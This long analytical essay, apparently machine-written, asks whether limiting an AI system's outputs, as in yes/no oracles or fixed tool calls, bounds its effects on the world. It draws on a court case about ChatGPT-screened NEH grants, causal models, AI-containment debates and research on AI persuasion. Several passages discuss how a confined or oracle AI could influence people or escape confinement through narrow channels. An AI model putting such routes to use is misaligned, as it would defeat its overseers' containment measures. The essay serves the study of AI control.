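# Does limiting what an AI can output limit its effects on the world?

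## What a narrow channel is and what it would mean to bound its effects

An artificial intelligence (AI) system acts on the world through its outputs, and the people who deploy it usually decide what form those outputs may take. They may limit it to writing text, calling a few pieces of software, or choosing from a short list. Any such interface is a *narrow channel*. Engineers use narrow channels for everyday reasons such as cost and reliability. AI safety researchers have also considered using them to contain a system whose goals or judgement nobody can be sure of. Whether they can do so depends on what an *intermediary* (a person, a program or an institution) does with the output.

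One example of a narrow channel is a system that may only answer yes or no when an official asks about a grant. A federal court in New York heard a similar case. In the spring of 2025, Justin Fox, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House office, was reviewing grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had already awarded. He gave ChatGPT a short description of each project and asked: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He told it to begin with yes or no and add a brief explanation, using fewer than 120 characters in total. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, counted 1,162 descriptions. Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) recounts in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that Fox combined the answers with ratings by the agency's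 own staff, and that in early April DOGE ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million.

Suppose a designer built a tool for this job that could output only "yes" or "no". The designer could promise the form of each answer, but it is much less clear what they could promise about its effects on the scholars, their books or the agency's budget.

### Three kinds of narrow channel

A text-only channel is the least restrictive kind of narrow channel. A chatbot such as ChatGPT, with its connections to other software switched off, can return any string of characters up to some length, and the effects of that text depend on the reader.

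With fixed tool calls, developers write a list of functions, each with a name and slots for its arguments. The model outputs a request to run one of them, and ordinary software carries it out. An online shop's support assistant might have functions to look up an order, refund it, and pass the customer to a human. Even a list this short allows a large number of possible outputs if one slot accepts free text, such as a note attached to the refund.

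A system's *menu* is the complete list of outputs it may give, and a short menu removes that freedom. A moderation model that must mark each post "keep", "hide" or "send to a reviewer" has a menu of three. The yes/no grant tool has a menu of two. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) treats a menu of two as the extreme version of its low-bandwidth oracle, a question-answering AI with a short list of permitted answers.

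Fox put the restriction in the prompt, but nothing enforced it. The prompt, as ACLS published it, also forbids the phrase "this description", yet one answer quoted in the court's opinion, about a history of plastics in American cities, contains that phrase and is more than 170 characters long. Enforcing a menu requires software outside the model that passes on the permitted items and discards everything else. Such software is easy to write. The harder question is whether limiting the output limits its effects, even when the software works perfectly.

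### Describing what an output changes

A structural causal model lets us state precisely what an output changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the field to the statistics of the 1920s, especially the work of the American biologist Sewall Wright. *A Theory of Structural Determination* defines a model as a set of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model; a set of endogenous variables, whose values the model computes; and one equation for each endogenous variable. In a drawing of the model, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. The *descendants* of a variable are the variables we can reach from it by following arrows forward.

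For the grant tool, let Q be the project description, A the tool's answer, S the rating that staff gave the project, D the official's decision to cancel or keep the grant, M the money the scholar receives, and B whether the scholar finishes the book. The equations are then:

A = f_A(Q, U_A)
S = f_S(Q, U_S)
D = f_D(A, S, U_D)
M = f_M(D, U_M)
B = f_B(M, U_B)

Each U is a noise term for causes not listed in the model. The descendants of the answer A are D, M and B.

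An intervention, written do(A=a), replaces the equation for A with A=a and leaves the other equations unchanged. Observing that the answer was yes is different, because a yes is also evidence about the description Q, and so about the staff rating S, which influences the decision separately. Intervening removes the arrow from Q to A and so isolates the effect of the answer itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably exogenous causal process with no essential connection to human action, so nobody has to enter the answer by hand.

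As an invented example, suppose the official cancels 90% of grants under do(A=yes) and 20% under do(A=no), and that scholars finish 80% of funded books and 30% of unfunded ones. The chance of a finished book is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35 under do(A=yes) and 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70 under do(A=no). Changing a one-word answer from no to yes therefore halves the chance that the book is finished. If the official ignores the tool, the two chances are equal and the answer has no effect.

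The NEH case may be closer to that second situation than the number of cancelled grants suggests. According to McMahon, DOGE also selected grants by keyword search and by whether the Biden administration had awarded them. Its cancellation lists included about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 Biden-era awards survived. The agency's acting chairman, who did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT, asked Fox to spare projects whose listed rationale showed no DEI component, but Fox and a colleague refused. A "no" from ChatGPT may therefore have protected very few grants. The case shows that officials will tie a very large decision to a yes/no question, but it is unknown how many grants different answers would have saved.

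### Closed and open worlds

According to ApXML, a site of machine-learning courses, leaving an arrow out of a causal model is a strong assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another. A designer who promises that the tool affects only D, M and B is assuming that every missing arrow is correctly left out. This assumes a *closed world*, in which the model contains every variable and causal path that matters. In an *open world*, causal paths exist that the model leaves out.

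Such paths are easy to find among the NEH grantees. Lee Jasperse lost $30,000 of NEH money and the Massachusetts Historical Society fellowship that depended on it. Nicole Jenkins had arranged leave from Howard University and passed up other funding. Two lawsuits, a dispute over documents and the disclosure of about 3,700 new records followed. The six-variable model includes none of this, and a designer could have added some of it and still missed the rest.

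The noise terms do not fill this gap, because U_D stands for unlisted causes of the official's decision, and nothing in the notation stands for unlisted *effects* of the answer. Philosophers discuss the general problem as one of aptness. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, asks what makes an interpreted model apt for analysing causation, starting from Blanchard and Schaffer's remark that any representation invites the question whether it is faithful to reality. Mathematics inside the model cannot answer that question, because a proof that no arrows lead from A to some variable holds in the world only if the world has no such path either.

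### Measuring the channel

The channel itself is easier to measure, because that requires no model of the world. A *bit* is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, and a choice from a menu of k items carries at most log2(k) bits. A yes/no answer therefore carries at most one bit, and an answer from a list of 1,024 items at most ten. Fox's format allowed far more, since a message of 119 characters, each drawn from the 95 printable characters of basic English text, can carry about 780 bits. Repeated use adds to the total, so 1,162 yes/no answers could carry up to 1,162 bits. Information theory can turn these limits into a certain kind of guarantee, but log2(k) depends only on the number of items on the menu, not on the effects of choosing each one.

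### Four senses of reach

The *reach* of a system is the effect its outputs have on the world, but people who argue about reach often mean different quantities. *Range* is the set of variables that the output affects. In the model, these are the descendants of A whose behaviour differs between do(A=yes) and do(A=no); in an open world there may be others. *Size* is how much the affected variables change, such as the number of dollars withheld or the drop in a book's chances from 0.70 to 0.35. *Duration* is how long the difference lasts.

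*Steering* is how precisely a system can select one outcome among many, which is easy to confuse with the size of its effects. Measuring steering requires a *baseline*, another way of choosing outputs to compare against, such as picking at random from the allowed outputs. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a practical version for research funding, which is to fund both the project the AI recommends and one drawn at random from the same list, then reward the AI according to how much better its choice turns out.

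A single yes/no answer gives the tool very little control over what happens. The tool can choose between two courses of events, but it can't specify a third, such as the scholar dropping the temple theft and writing about shipping. Limiting the tool to one bit doesn't limit the size of the effect, though. If the official doubles the grant, twice as much money depends on the same bit, and an official could make the agency's entire budget depend on one question without giving the tool any more possible answers.

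Limiting an output also doesn't limit how long its effects last. DOGE sent its notices over three days in April 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* records that the court suspended the cancellations that summer, without directly ordering the agency to pay, and ruled them unlawful on May 7, 2026. The government appealed in July, and the case was still open in late August. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, had a $60,000 award for a book, and her grant period ended on April 30, 2026, a week before the ruling. The court, itself an intermediary, tried to reduce the effect by ordering the government to rescind the cancellations, but it could not restore the year grantees had lost.

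Limiting one of the other quantities doesn't limit the rest either. A rule that confined the tool to very small grants would cap the size of each answer's effect, but across a thousand answers the tool could still shape in fine detail which subjects scholars study. If the tool's answer affected only the agency's total budget, the effect would have a tiny range but could still be enormous in size. And if every cancellation lapsed after a month, a scholar who had already turned down a year's teaching would still be without the income. A designer who claims to have bounded a system's effects therefore has to say which of the four quantities the restriction bounds, and what assumptions about the outside world that bound depends on.

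### The oracle and the two theses

The proposal to contain a powerful AI by letting it only answer questions is older than today's chatbots. Writers on the subject call such a system an *oracle*, a name that *Oracle AI*, a wiki page on the forum LessWrong, credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued against the proposal in *Dreams of Friendliness*, saying that an optimiser much more powerful than its users, and without their values, is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". Answering correctly is a goal like any other, and as LessWrong summarises the argument, more computing power could help such a system reach it.

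In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the oracle as a safety measure. They reviewed control methods, including physical confinement and attempts to program the AI to only answer questions, and considered the psychological weaknesses of the people asking. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. LessWrong reports the conclusion as "probably" safer, which is a stronger claim than the paper's abstract makes.

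That verdict leaves room for two opposed theses. One is that a narrow channel does bound a system's effects. A few lines of ordinary code can enforce a menu of outputs, and nobody has to understand the model's goals or inner workings. The system then contributes only its choice of item. If the rest of the world is held fixed, a menu of two items allows only two probability distributions over the future, however intelligent the system is. Its users can think through both before they ask, and decline to ask if either looks bad. They can also install a *checker*, a trusted procedure that accepts or rejects an output before anyone uses it. On this view, a few bits can influence the future only a little, and any harm would have to come through people who still make their own decisions. Armstrong and O'Rourke accordingly judge it highly unlikely that a yes or no answer alone would lead to an oracle's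 release from confinement.

The opposing view is that the restriction applies only to the output, while the effects come about through people, software and institutions that the menu of allowed outputs does not govern. Users consult a system because they intend to act differently depending on its answer. A channel whose outputs changed nothing would be safe but useless, so every useful channel has further effects. Its users can also raise the stakes at any time without changing the menu. Even if they think through both answers in advance, their model of the world may lack the causal path that matters. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that even an AI perfectly confined to answering questions can affect the world through its answers. In a taxonomy reported on LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser argues that an oracle with goals of its own is not causally isolated, because it has an input and an output.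 A very intelligent one could have deep effects through even these limited channels, so he concludes that it would be safe only if its goals were fully compatible with human goals.

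## Why restricting an action does not remove the causal paths that lead from it

A structural causal model makes precise the claim that a restriction governs only the output. Suppose the grant tool could at first write any message of up to 119 characters, and the designer then limits it to "yes" and "no". Its answer, A, can now take only two values. The official still reads the answer and decides, so the equation for the decision, D = f_D(A, S, U_D), still contains A. The equations for the scholar's money and book also stay the same. An arrow runs from A to each variable whose equation contains A, and the designer has changed none of those equations, so A keeps all its outgoing arrows and all its descendants.

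This reasoning also applies to arrows the designer never drew. If a journalist reads the answers and writes about them, the article depends on A whether or not the causal model has a variable for it. Removing an arrow requires changing what happens at the receiving end, for example by withholding the answer from the official.

A causal arrow can stay in place, however, and make no difference for some values. *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems* (2024) gives an example in which X can be a0, a1, b0 or b1, and Y always gets the same letter as X. If the letter is a, Y's digit depends on X's digit and on chance. If the letter is b, it depends only on chance. Somebody free to pick any value of X can influence Y, but somebody restricted to b0 and b1 cannot. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) distinguishes a causal link that is physically switched off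 from one that is only hidden because the observed values stay where changing the cause does not change the effect.

A menu can hide a link in the same way. If the official cancels a grant on both "yes" and "possibly", a tool limited to those two answers has no effect on the decision, although A has the same descendants as before. But to choose such a menu, the designer has to know how the official treats each answer, and nobody knows this for a path the model leaves out. Counting the items doesn't help either, because two menus of the same size can differ in effect, as when choosing between b0 and b1 has no effect on Y but choosing between a0 and b0 changes its letter.

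### A linear example

Some invented numbers show how far a designer's estimate can miss. A research tool gives a small company's shares a score A between 0 and 1, and Y is the amount people spend on those shares, in thousands of dollars. The designer's model contains one path: the client who asked for the score spends $500 more if it is 1 than if it is 0. The designer has left out another path. The client posts the score online, and a score of 1 leads ten more newsletters to mention the company than a score of 0 does. Each mention brings in 20 buyers, who spend $300 each. With N for the number of mentions and B for the number of buyers, the equations are:

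N = 10A + U_N
B = 20N + U_B
Y = 0.5A + 0.3B + U_Y

In a linear model, the effect along a causal path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows, and the total effect is the sum of the effects along all causal paths, as *Graphical Criteria for Efficient Total Effect Estimation via Adjustment* (2019) sets out. The path through the newsletters contributes 10 × 20 × 0.3 = 60, and the client's own purchase contributes 0.5. Raising the score from 0 to 1 therefore adds $60,500 of spending, 121 times what the designer expects.

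Suppose the tool can give any of 1,000 evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1, and the designer restricts it to 0 and 1. The largest effect is the total effect multiplied by the distance between the highest and lowest scores. That distance is 1 in both cases, so the restriction does not reduce the largest effect.

| Menu | Most bits per score | Largest effect the designer expects | Largest actual effect |
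|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 scores from 0 to 1 | 9.97 | $500 | $60,500 |
| 0 and 1 only | 1 | $500 | $60,500 |
| 0 and 0.01 only | 1 | $5 | $605 |

Cutting the tool's output from 1,000 possible scores to two removes nearly nine bits and reduces its ability to steer the extra spending. Before the cut, the tool could set that spending to any of 1,000 levels about $61 apart. Afterwards, it can only choose between nothing and $60,500. But the typical effect may grow. A company that deserved a score of 0.6 would have attracted $36,300 of extra spending before the cut, but it attracts the full $60,500 if the tool has to round its score up to 1.

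The output restriction in the last row of the table does limit the size of the effect, by moving the two scores closer together. The number of scores does not matter. But the designer has to know the total effect to work out how close the scores must be. A designer who wants to keep extra spending to $500 and believes the total effect is 0.5 will allow any score from 0 to 1. The total effect is actually 60.5, so the scores would have to be less than 0.0083 apart. The problem is worse with words, because "yes" and "no" are no particular distance apart until somebody reacts to them.

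The 60 in this example is invented. An omitted path might instead have a product of 0.001, or of −0.5, which would exactly cancel the effect of the client's purchase. The example shows only that a short menu of outputs does not rule out a large effect. How often real outputs have large effects along unmodelled paths depends on the world in which the AI produces them.

### Yudkowsky's argument from an unknown world

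Yudkowsky addressed that question in a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be deadly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has since published a later edition of the list. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities at least as broad as a human's. An AGI's outputs, he writes, have effects only through the real world, a "huge, not-fully-known-to-us domain". He concludes that people cannot tell by inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good.

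The argument assumes that outputs have their consequences through the world, that people don't fully know that world, and that they would need to know it to judge an output. Other items on the list also assume that the AI knows more about the relevant domain than its users do.

It is close to a truism that an AI's outputs have effects through the world, and this applies to existing systems as much as to AGI. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note that even a text-only interface can provide indirect influence when people rely on its recommendations, and that stopping a system may prevent further damage but doesn't undo what people have already done with its outputs. Their paper is a conceptual framework without measurements, and they caution that having a channel of influence doesn't establish that harm will follow. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy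 (2020) argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, but grants that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable and safe because people can verify its source code. Even then, the verification covers only the program's moves, so if two people have bet a house on the game, a verified move can still make one of them lose it.

People can make reliable predictions about many parts of the world without fully knowing any of them, so the premise that they don't fully know the world is also true, but weaker than it sounds. A shop that lets an assistant refund purchases of up to $50, for example, knows most of what matters about a refund. Yudkowsky's best illustration of the premise is an air conditioner shown to people of the thirteenth century. Even with the correct design in front of them, they would not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine uses regularities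 of nature that they haven't discovered. He suggests that the human mind is a similarly ill-understood domain. The premise is therefore strongest when the output is a new kind of design or a text meant to influence its readers, and weakest when it is a routine instruction to a familiar office.

The assumption that the AI knows more than its users depends heavily on how much the channel can carry. Yudkowsky says that people cannot check all the possibilities a smarter system examines. That is plausible for free text but not for a menu of two answers, where a better-informed system could use its advantage only in choosing between them. Yudkowsky's claims about channels vary. In one place he says that a sufficiently powerful system could gain overwhelming capabilities through any "medium-bandwidth" channel, and in another that producing outputs which humans look at is probably enough for a system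 much smarter than they are. He gives no number of bits for either claim, so neither shows that a single yes or no would be enough.

However, unknown causal paths matter even when no clever system exploits them. The share-scoring tool adds $60,000 of spending without any information about newsletters, through its designer's bad luck or carelessness. A system with that information could pick which company benefited.

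The weakest step in Yudkowsky's argument is the inference that people can't judge an output if they don't know the causal paths that lead from it. People seldom judge by inspection alone. They give a new drug to a few patients before giving it to thousands, and they limit losses whose source they can't foresee. Yudkowsky objects to relying on trials because nobody learns from one that kills everyone. He also denies that people could check any AI plan powerful enough to keep the world safe from other AI. For ordinary systems, whose mistakes people can survive and learn from, his argument shows that inspecting an output doesn't guarantee it is safe, but not that people can know nothing about its consequences.

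### The computability argument

If people cannot trace the consequences of an output, software may not be able to do it for them either. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm humans.

The proof that no procedure can always decide whether a program harms humans relies on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Suppose a procedure, Harm(R, D), could always correctly decide whether program R, given input D, harms humans. For any program T and input I, we could then write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where it cannot hurt anyone, and then executes an instruction that harms humans. The new program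 would harm humans exactly when T finishes, so applying Harm to it would show whether T finishes. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any human. They assume that the system can simulate any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and that its language contains an explicit instruction that harms humans. They conclude that no algorithm can contain every such system. They accept that approximate methods might work, with an error rate that could be very small but never zero.

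The next month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers can likewise design code to be verifiable, and could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines.

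Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They note that formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs, already works in areas such as train scheduling, but only for highly restricted programs and inputs. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not accept such restrictions. CSER's reply is more convincing, because a system can work on a hard problem without being able to run every possible program, and the impossibility result assumes that it can. But CSER also concedes that an AI system's consequences may be very hard to predict in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

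The theorem matters even less when the menu of outputs is short. Suppose the grant tool has a time limit, and simple software sends "no" if the tool hasn't answered by then. The output is always one of two words, so the designer doesn't need to solve the halting problem or predict which word will come out. If both words are harmless whatever the question, no program behind the channel can do harm through its answer.

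The designer still has no way to establish that "yes" is harmless. The theorem does not help, because the harm in its proof is an instruction inside the program, while the harm at the NEH came from what officials did with their authority over grants. No theorem prevents a designer from foreseeing that harm, but the designer lacks the necessary knowledge about officials, scholars and courts.

### Why most outputs come to little

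Everyday experience gives the designer reason to expect that limiting an AI's outputs will limit its effects. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves note that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war. People open apps all day and it doesn't happen. Similarly, most chatbot answers reach one reader, who uses them for some small purpose or forgets them.

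The linear model can represent this too. An effect shrinks along a path whose coefficients are below 1, so three arrows of 0.3 each give a product of 0.027. But repetition can increase the total effect. If each newsletter mention prompts r further mentions on average, and each of those prompts r more, one original mention leads to 1 + r + r² + … mentions in total. For r below 1, the sum is 1/(1 − r), which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. The equations leave out the finite number of newsletters and the finite money of their readers, which eventually stop the growth, but the combined money of all those readers is a very high limit.

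Institutions also slow AI's effects on the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of social transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They regard institutions as an important source of stability and give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor had similarly argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that in many domains the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons.

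Society tends to change slowly, which is a good reason to expect a typical output to have modest effects. It doesn't guarantee that every output will, because a slow average leaves room for fast exceptions. DOGE sent its cancellation notices in three days, but the court trying to undo the damage took thirteen months to rule them unlawful.

How much institutions dampen an AI's effects can also change. Kapoor and colleagues want institutional reform and ask whether drug testing could be faster and more efficient. If testing becomes faster, a discovery made by AI will reach patients sooner, as they intend, but so will a mistake that the faster tests miss. A designer who had counted on years of trials to limit an AI's effects would have to reassess them.

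The harm from a disturbance also depends on where it enters a system. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how a local failure may branch, stop or reverse as it moves between sectors such as electricity, communications and transport. Backup suppliers and emergency procedures can interrupt it, and a response can dampen it. But a small disruption to a critical service may do more harm than a large failure in an isolated one, and safeguards that look separate can fail together if they rely on the same infrastructure. To guarantee that damping limits an AI's effects, a designer would have to show that it holds on every path from the output, including paths missing from the model.

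### Capping an intermediary

A limit placed on an intermediary can bound size without all that knowledge. Return to the share-scoring tool, and suppose that every newsletter reader buys through the same broker. The broker decides to accept no more than $5,000 of orders for the company's shares from these readers. The last equation becomes:

Y = 0.5A + min(5, 0.3B) + U_Y

Moving the score from 0 to 1 can now add at most $5,500, where it used to add $60,500. This limit holds whether the menu has two scores or 1,000. It would also hold if 100 newsletters picked up the score, when the old equation would have given more than $600,000. The broker doesn't need to know how newsletters behave, or even that the tool exists.

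The cap affects only the paths that run through the broker. If the client's bank had imposed a $200 limit on the client instead of this cap, the total would have fallen from $60,500 to $60,200. If some newsletter readers told friends, who bought another $15,000 through other brokers, the total with the $5,000 cap would be $20,500.

*A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) defines a measure of this gap, the controlled total effect, which is the sum of all the effects that do not pass through a chosen set of variables. If the chosen variable is the amount the broker accepts from newsletter readers, the controlled total effect is 0.5 + 15 = 15.5. Even if the broker refused all of those orders, $15,500 of extra spending would remain. The designer could calculate that figure only by knowing about the friends, so in an open world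 the designer still has the problem of finding which paths a cap has missed.

A cap also limits only the quantity it applies to. Orders worth $5,000 might raise the price of a rarely traded share, and a lender might then treat the company as sounder than it is. The size of that further effect depends on how strongly the price and the lender respond, which the broker doesn't control. Effects can also add up over time, as a limit of $5,000 a day allows $1.25 million in orders over 250 trading days. And people can loosen a limit later. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that operators may expand a system's role, so the restrictions at the start of a deployment are incomplete evidence of the limits that will apply later.

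At the NEH, a comparable cap would have been a rule that no official could cancel more than, say, $1 million of grants in a month without a vote of the agency's advisory council. This rule would have limited the money at stake in an official's decisions, regardless of what ChatGPT answered or how long its answers were. It would not have protected a scholar whose grant was cancelled within the limit. Someone with authority over the officials would also have had to impose it. The designer of an AI tool can usually restrict the tool's outputs without anyone else's agreement, but has no such authority over a government office, a broker or a newsletter.

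## How people and institutions carry text into the world

How far an output's effects spread depends on how officials, brokers, newsletters and others respond to it, which a designer can rarely limit. Text usually changes little until somebody reads it, comes to believe something and makes a decision. Sometimes an institution then acts on that decision. The effect can die out or grow at any of these steps.

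Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 people that a charity is well run. Half of them read the answer, a tenth of those readers come to believe it, and a tenth of the believers give the charity $20. The charity receives five donations, for a total of $100. Now suppose the chatbot also tells someone who runs a foundation and can give away $1 million on her own authority. With the same odds at each step, she has a 1 in 200 chance of giving the money to the charity. She will probably give nothing, but her expected donation is $5,000, fifty times the total from the other thousand people.

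Most of the research is about people like the thousand small donors. Evidence about people like the foundation's head comes mainly from inquiries into decisions that went wrong.

### From reading to belief

The simplest way for text to have a larger effect is to reach more readers. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and political campaigns now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. A human canvasser can hold only one such conversation at a time. But an answer has no effect this way if nobody reads it, and many readers don't believe what they read.

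Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how far text changes belief. They ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue before and after a conversation of two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for one side. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, participants moved 11.8 percentage points towards the model's side with the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 10.5 points with GPT-4.5, and 9.1 points with xAI's Grok-3. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

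In the same experiments, some participants read a single 200-word message and could not reply. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5, so limiting the models to one message removed only about a third of the effect. The message alone still moved opinion by about seven points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested how much more persuasive a model becomes when its replies are selected for persuasiveness. At each turn, a second model, trained to predict changes of opinion, picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. A choice among 12 carries at most 3.6 bits. This selection made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive, but commercial models only about 0.6 points. The choice therefore mattered less than the argument already in every candidate reply.

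Of the persuasion strategies tried in the British experiments, telling a model to give information worked best. It raised the model's persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, and each extra checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the participant, which many people fear most, never added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages tailored to American readers were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Unlike the British experiments, it also found no clear gain from conversation. The evidence that tailoring adds little is therefore stronger than the evidence that conversation adds a lot.

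Readers' distrust of a source can reduce an output's effect without any change to the channel. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT spent three rounds trying to talk people out of economic misconceptions. It was less persuasive when participants were led to believe it was politically biased.

None of these experiments shows an upper limit on how persuasive more capable systems could be. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model trained with ten times the computing power would gain about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that they treat as equal in scale differed by 3.5 points because of later training, so scale alone doesn't predict persuasiveness well. Human ability isn't the limit either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers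 from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions, and reports that the AI was more persuasive than the experts.

### From belief to vote

A change of opinion matters more if it changes what somebody does. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the 2,306 participants in the American study first said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The researchers told the model to be respectful and rely on facts.

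Smithsonian Magazine reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris after talking with a pro-Harris bot, and Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump after talking with a pro-Trump bot. In Canada and Poland, the average shift was about ten points. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. David Rand, a senior author, said that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland changed how they said they would vote, according to The Star's *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

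An election can turn a small average shift into a change of government. Suppose five million people vote and one candidate trails by 50,000 votes, or one percentage point. Each person who switches to the trailing candidate closes the gap by two votes, so 25,000 switches would produce a tie. If one in ten of the leader's supporters switched after a conversation, the trailing campaign would need 250,000 conversations with them to tie. If only a third of those switches lasted until election day, it would need 750,000. If the leader were ahead by 20 points, the same 750,000 conversations would not change who won.

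Real campaigns face obstacles that the experiments avoided. A campaign has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot for several minutes, and its opponents can run chatbots too. Saying how one would vote is also easier than voting. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that it is unclear whether the effects would appear in real political settings. The experiments show that conversation can change how people say they will vote, but they don't show that a chatbot has decided an election.

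### Feeds that only put posts in order

A chatbot can write any argument, whereas a system that ranks a social media feed can only put existing posts in order. Ten posts can appear in about 3.6 million orders, so a ranking of ten carries just under 22 bits, which is less information than five characters of ordinary English text can carry. Feed ranking is therefore a good test of whether a system with a very small set of actions can still change what people think.

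Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, ran a ten-day experiment on X, formerly Twitter, with 1,256 volunteers. They used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or opposition to democratic principles, then moved these posts down the feed for some participants and up for others. Participants who saw fewer of the posts felt warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder, in each case by roughly two points on a 100-point scale. Seeing more of the posts also made people sadder and angrier straight away.

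Two points is a small effect, and ten days is a short time. But the researchers changed only how prominent some posts were. Other people had written all of the posts, so a designer who inspected each one separately would have found nothing written by the ranking system.

In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Each assignment was one bit of information, although the algorithm then made many further choices about the order of posts. Among users who had started with a chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions in a conservative direction. According to an extract from the paper, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important,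 and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, reports that the switch had no effect on which party people said they belonged to.

The experiment's most important result for a narrow channel is that switching the algorithm off did not reverse the change in opinion. While it was on, users had followed conservative activist accounts, and they kept following them afterwards, so those accounts' posts still appeared in the chronological feed. A designer who modelled only how ranking changes what users read, and thereby their opinions, would have missed that it also changes which accounts they follow, which continues to affect what they read after the ranking system has stopped.

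The X experiment may also explain an older result that seems to conflict with it. In a large study during the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta turned off Facebook's algorithm and found no measurable effect on political attitudes, according to Bocconi University, where Gauthier works. People have often taken this as evidence that feeds don't influence opinion, but the users studied already had an algorithmic feed, and the X experiment suggests that removing the algorithm leaves some of its earlier effects in place. This explanation isn't certain, because Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 had different users, owners and algorithms. The Facebook result still shows that changing how a feed is ranked doesn't always change political attitudes, even during an election.

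### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast is often a single number, which is an even more limited output than a feed. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts (*Performative Prediction*, 2020). A published warning that a bank may fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, which makes failure more likely. A warning about a traffic jam can make the jam less likely, because drivers who hear it take another road. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two kinds of prediction self-fulfilling and self-negating (*Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, 2023).

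Let p be the published probability of an event, and let g(p) be the probability that the event happens after people react to p. A forecast is *self-confirming* if g(p) = p, meaning that it is correct after people react to it. If g is continuous, at least one such forecast exists, because g(p) is at least p when p = 0 and at most p when p = 1, so the two must be equal at some p from 0 to 1.

Several self-confirming forecasts are possible if people react strongly enough. Between any two of them, g(p) rises by as much as p does, so its average slope is 1. If the slope of g is below 1 everywhere, there is only one such forecast.

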